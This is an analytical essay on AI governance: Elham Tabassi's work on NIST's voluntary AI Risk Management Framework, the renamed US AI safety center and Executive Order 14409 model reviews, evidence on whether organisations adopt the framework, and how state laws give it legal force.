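The instruction is hard to reconcile with Tabassi's statement to AP that NIST is the final author of everything it produces, though the administration could reply that the references it wants removed were political. The critics were right that AI would expose the agency to political pressure. They were probably wrong to attribute so much of that danger to the safety institute, because the plan also targets the AI RMF, which Congress ordered and NIST published before the institute existed.

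### From Executive Order 14110 to 14409

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, seven weeks before Tabassi started at Brookings. The AI Safety Institute stayed open and became CAISI later that year. It continued to test models before release under voluntary agreements, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

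CAISI has struggled to keep its leaders. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, Axios reported. A Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks.

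It had not done so by 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. By then other staff had left and the government had renamed the body again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center's allocation was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. So the concern about capacity that AP raised with Tabassi in 2024 remained after she left NIST.

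Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations determines whether the model qualifies. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause under which these provisions cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

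The order also answers a version of AP's earlier question about who selects the models. The National Security Agency leads work on the classified test, with White House officials, the Defense Department and the federal cybersecurity agency. NIST has a consultative role in a related part of the order. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety towards security. It warns that the reviews will miss risks if large developers decline to take part, the definition of a qualifying model is too narrow or 30 days is too short.

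Participation is voluntary, as it was with the AI RMF, but the government has disclosed far less than NIST did while drafting that framework. The administration completed its testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in November the administration declined to give key documents to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite an earlier agreement to settle a freedom of information dispute.

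CAISI's test results are also no longer public. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described an instruction to stop publishing reports on leading models, and the Associated Press story on ABC News confirmed in November that publication had stopped. Some secrecy is reasonable when a report could help an attacker, and the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not guarantee public results. But companies cannot learn from a failure that only the government and one developer know about, which removes much of the benefit Tabassi expected from measurement. NIST still runs other evaluations, including a programme that grades models in selected areas with data held for that purpose, described in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

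CAISSI has also moved closer to the president's staff. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would work under the White House's science and cybersecurity chiefs because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story that ABC News carried in November, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think the move could bring CAISSI more influence and money. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a result, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing because the reports are unpublished.

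In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to go beyond voluntary measures and mandate federal safety standards and independent testing, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. Their proposal would make standards legally binding, which NIST cannot do. It would also need the agreed definitions and tests that Tabassi said lawmakers should have before requiring AI to be safe.

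## Do organisations follow a voluntary framework, and does it change what they do?

Tabassi acknowledged to TIME in September 2023 that use of a voluntary tool is hard to measure, but said NIST learned of a new organisation using the AI RMF every day. Organisations don't have to register with NIST to use the framework or report back afterwards, so she asked them to tell the agency what they were doing with it. She called measuring the framework's effectiveness "an accountability thing" and said it mattered to her personally.

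Reports that companies volunteer to NIST are likely to make the framework look more useful than it is, because companies with a success to describe have more reason to write in than those that read the framework and didn't use it.

Even an accurate report may not mean much has changed. A bank that commented on a draft of the AI RMF can accurately say it took part in the process, but its staff may never open the final version. If the bank then announces that its lending software is "aligned" with the framework, it may only have matched its existing paperwork to NIST's headings. It has changed its practice only if it does something it would not otherwise have done, such as withdrawing software that refuses too many reliable payers.

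| Evidence Tabassi offered | The most it supports |
|---|---|
| More than 240 organisations took part in the drafting and sent over 600 sets of comments | Wide participation |
| Microsoft said it had aligned its internal practices with the AI RMF | A public claim of alignment by one large company |
| The Department of Labor was building its own profile in 2023 | An intention to adapt the framework |
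| Companies described how they used it, and NIST posted some of these accounts | Use by some companies, in their own words |
| NIST and others published crosswalks to OECD and ISO documents | Demand for comparing the AI RMF with other documents |

A crosswalk is a table that matches the parts of one framework to the parts of another. NIST published several with the AI RMF, and the American group that contributes to ISO's work on AI later wrote more. Tabassi told Werbach in April 2024 that she took this as a sign that people were using the framework, since they would not otherwise need crosswalks. Her inference is reasonable, but a company that already follows an ISO standard could use a crosswalk to claim alignment with the AI RMF without doing anything new.

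Tabassi had better evidence that NIST had influenced other institutions' documents. NIST based its definition of an AI system on the OECD's and improved it after public comments. The OECD then adopted some of the improvements.

### What surveys have found

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives independent figures from a survey of business leaders, carried out with the consultancy McKinsey, in several regions but not China. In 2025, 33% of respondents named the AI RMF as an influence on their responsible AI practices, 36% named ISO/IEC 42001, a formal standard for managing AI, and 60% named the European Union's data protection law. The AI RMF did well for a voluntary American framework, given that the European law is binding and carries large fines.

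IANS Research's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), an article for corporate security chiefs, puts the share of organisations "aligning" to the AI RMF higher, at 61%. Being influenced by a framework is different from aligning to it, so the 33% and 61% figures do not show that use nearly doubled in a year. Both figures are also self-reported.

The Stanford survey has some data on harm, but not on how the AI RMF affected it. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents. Among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. Yet 25% of respondents said their responsible AI policies had reduced incidents, up from 17% a year earlier. These answers cover policies of every kind, and incidents could rise because companies use more AI, even if the policies work.

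### Why following the framework may not reduce risk

A simulation published in July 2026 suggests how an organisation could follow the AI RMF and still change little. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, had the AI model GPT-5.5 play four people at a lender: a top executive, a divisional executive, a middle manager and the employee in charge of the system. Each received the AI RMF and a problem to solve, such as an unexplained gap in lending to a legally protected group. The lender used a conventional model that scores applicants in half the cases, and a language-model assistant that helped staff assess loans in the rest.

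The researchers generated 120 answers and had a language model grade them. Every answer turned the framework into suitable tasks for the person's job. Only 57 earned full marks for helping the lender govern the system, for example by getting a problem to someone who could act on it, and only 22 for plausibly reducing risk.

Governance scores rose sharply with seniority. All 30 of the top executive's answers earned full marks, compared with 18 of the divisional executive's, 6 of the middle manager's and 3 of the system owner's. The people closest to the software could see a problem and record it, but often could not stop the software or pay for a fix.

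The type of software mattered too. Seventeen of the 60 answers about the scoring model earned full marks for reducing risk, compared with 5 of the 60 about the assistant. Staff can test a scoring model and adjust its thresholds. The assistant's risks came largely from how staff relied on it, and none of the 20 answers about over-reliance and gradual changes in work habits earned full marks for reducing that risk.

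Simons and Broniatowski do not claim to predict how real organisations behave, and a language model both wrote and graded the answers. The result on seniority also follows partly from the set-up, which gave the executives more authority from the start. The simulation helps explain how a framework can produce paperwork without reducing risk, but it cannot show how often this happens.

### How to measure the effect

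None of these surveys or simulations measures whether the AI RMF has prevented harm. Lane (2026), in a report for NIST titled *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, found very little earlier work on whether standards in general achieve their goals, and no shared method for measuring their effect on innovation and trust.

Lane proposes evaluating standards with a method that economists already use for public programmes. A standard's developers would first write down what they expect it to achieve and how. Evaluators would then estimate what would have happened without the standard, usually by following a comparison group.

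Suppose, for illustration, that lenders adopting a standard cut the share of reliable applicants they wrongly refuse from 10% to 6%. It would be tempting to credit the standard with the whole fall of 4 percentage points. But if the share at other lenders fell from 12% to 10% over the same period, some improvement was probably coming anyway. The estimated effect is the difference between the two falls:

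(10 − 6) − (12 − 10) = 2 percentage points

This estimate is right only if both groups would have improved equally without the standard. That is doubtful when the standard is voluntary, because organisations choose whether to adopt it. If careful lenders are more likely to adopt the standard and would have improved faster anyway, the estimate includes improvement that the standard did not cause.

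Lane discusses formal standards from bodies such as ISO, not the AI RMF, and no one had yet applied the proposal to any standard. The same reasoning would work for the AI RMF if evaluators could find out who uses it and how. Tabassi's requests for reports would help with that, but evaluators would also need data from organisations that do not use the framework.

### Penalties and secrecy

In *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu (2026) argues that voluntary rules cannot hold companies to account by themselves. Companies that ignore them face no legal penalty, only damage to their reputations. The public may also learn little about how the rules were written or whether anyone follows them. Liu criticises voluntary rules in general, including the model reviews under Executive Order 14409, and gives the AI RMF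 as one example.

NIST posted the comments it received on the AI RMF and recordings of its workshops, as Tabassi said in the *AI Risk Management* podcast episode, so the complaint about secret drafting does not apply to the framework. The complaint about secrecy afterwards does, since NIST itself has to ask who uses it.

Tabassi offered a partial reply when she told Werbach that organisations adopt what they have helped to shape, and guidance is also quicker to revise than law. This helps explain why a third of surveyed businesses would name a document that nobody enforces, but voluntary guidance offers little protection against a company that profits from ignoring it.

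### How law can give voluntary guidance force

Liu does not want to abandon voluntary rules, but to use them as a first draft of binding ones. The model is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, whose structure Tabassi's team borrowed for the AI RMF because organisations had received it well. It gained force in stages:

- In 2014 NIST published it as voluntary guidance.
- In 2016 officials reorganised the annual security audits of federal agencies around its five functions.
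- In 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to use it. They had 90 days to report on their progress, and those that did badly risked cuts to their technology budgets.
- Government contractors and other companies then began to adopt it. Ohio, Utah and other states gave companies that followed it, or a similar standard, a legal defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

President Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles from 2012, had no such success. A 2015 draft bill to make it enforceable found no sponsors in Congress. Liu attributes the difference to the government's control over its own agencies and contractors, which it lacked over companies such as Facebook. The government buys a great deal of AI, so it could require suppliers to follow the AI RMF, but that requirement would not apply to a landlord who screens tenants with privately bought software. Liu's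 history is evidence that a voluntary framework can become compulsory for some organisations, but it does not show that the Cybersecurity Framework reduced the number of breaches.

States have tried to give the AI RMF force in a similar way. Colorado's original AI Act recognised it, alongside ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for an affirmative defence, which lets a defendant escape liability by proving certain facts. But Colorado repealed and replaced that Act in 2026, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026).

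Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, also protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The law refers to the latest version of the profile, so federal officials can change one of the routes to legal protection in Texas by revising the profile, without a vote in the state legislature.

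California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are stricter. They require large developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks, in California since January 2026 and in New York from January 2027. California can also fine a developer that breaks its published framework. These laws address much of Liu's criticism for the developers they cover, because outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its promises. But each developer still writes its own framework, so it keeps much of the freedom the AI RMF gives it to set its own risk tolerance. Neither law would cover the bank that only buys lending software.

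### Her work on voluntary reporting at Brookings

At Brookings, Tabassi has helped study what companies disclose voluntarily. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which she described in April 2024 as good progress. Since 2025 the OECD has published organisations' answers to 39 questions about how they manage AI risks. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) assessed the first round. Tabassi was one of its ten authors and gave the welcome at its launch event, Brookings' *On the Road to the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

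The team read all 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people and interviewed others who had designed or used the scheme. It recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and the largest group was researchers, so the survey is a poor guide to what AI companies in general think. The findings about the published reports do not depend on the survey.

Those reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models, so the reports were hard to compare. Most did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones. The organisations described red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or other results. Some of the large developers under the closest public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have, and pointed readers to their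 own policy documents.

Bogen and colleagues found that writing a report can help a company settle who is responsible for a risk and notice gaps in its policies. This gives some support to voluntary reporting, although the finding rests largely on what participants said.

Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop the reporting scheme submitted a report. This also weakens Tabassi's argument that taking part in developing a framework leads organisations to adopt it.

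The team recommended clearer questions, more figures and examples of good answers. It also wanted organisations to disclose whether their claims had been independently audited, and governments to consider rewarding good reports when they buy AI. The scheme's sanction is mild, since the OECD may remove an organisation from a webpage for giving inaccurate information or acting against its report. In March 2026 OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* announced a simpler second version. A shorter form may attract more companies, but it will make companies easier to compare only if it includes questions about specific results.

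Google, Microsoft and Amazon give money to Brookings, and one author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by publication. Amazon had also submitted one of the reports under review. These are conflicts of interest, but the findings criticise large developers and show little sign of having been softened.

The Brookings study suggests that Tabassi's emphasis has changed since she left government. At NIST she presented flexibility mainly as a strength, while the study also describes its drawbacks and calls for evidence that would let outsiders check a company's claims. But she is one of its ten authors, and it keeps participation voluntary and proposes no fines, so it is not evidence that she now favours compulsory rules.
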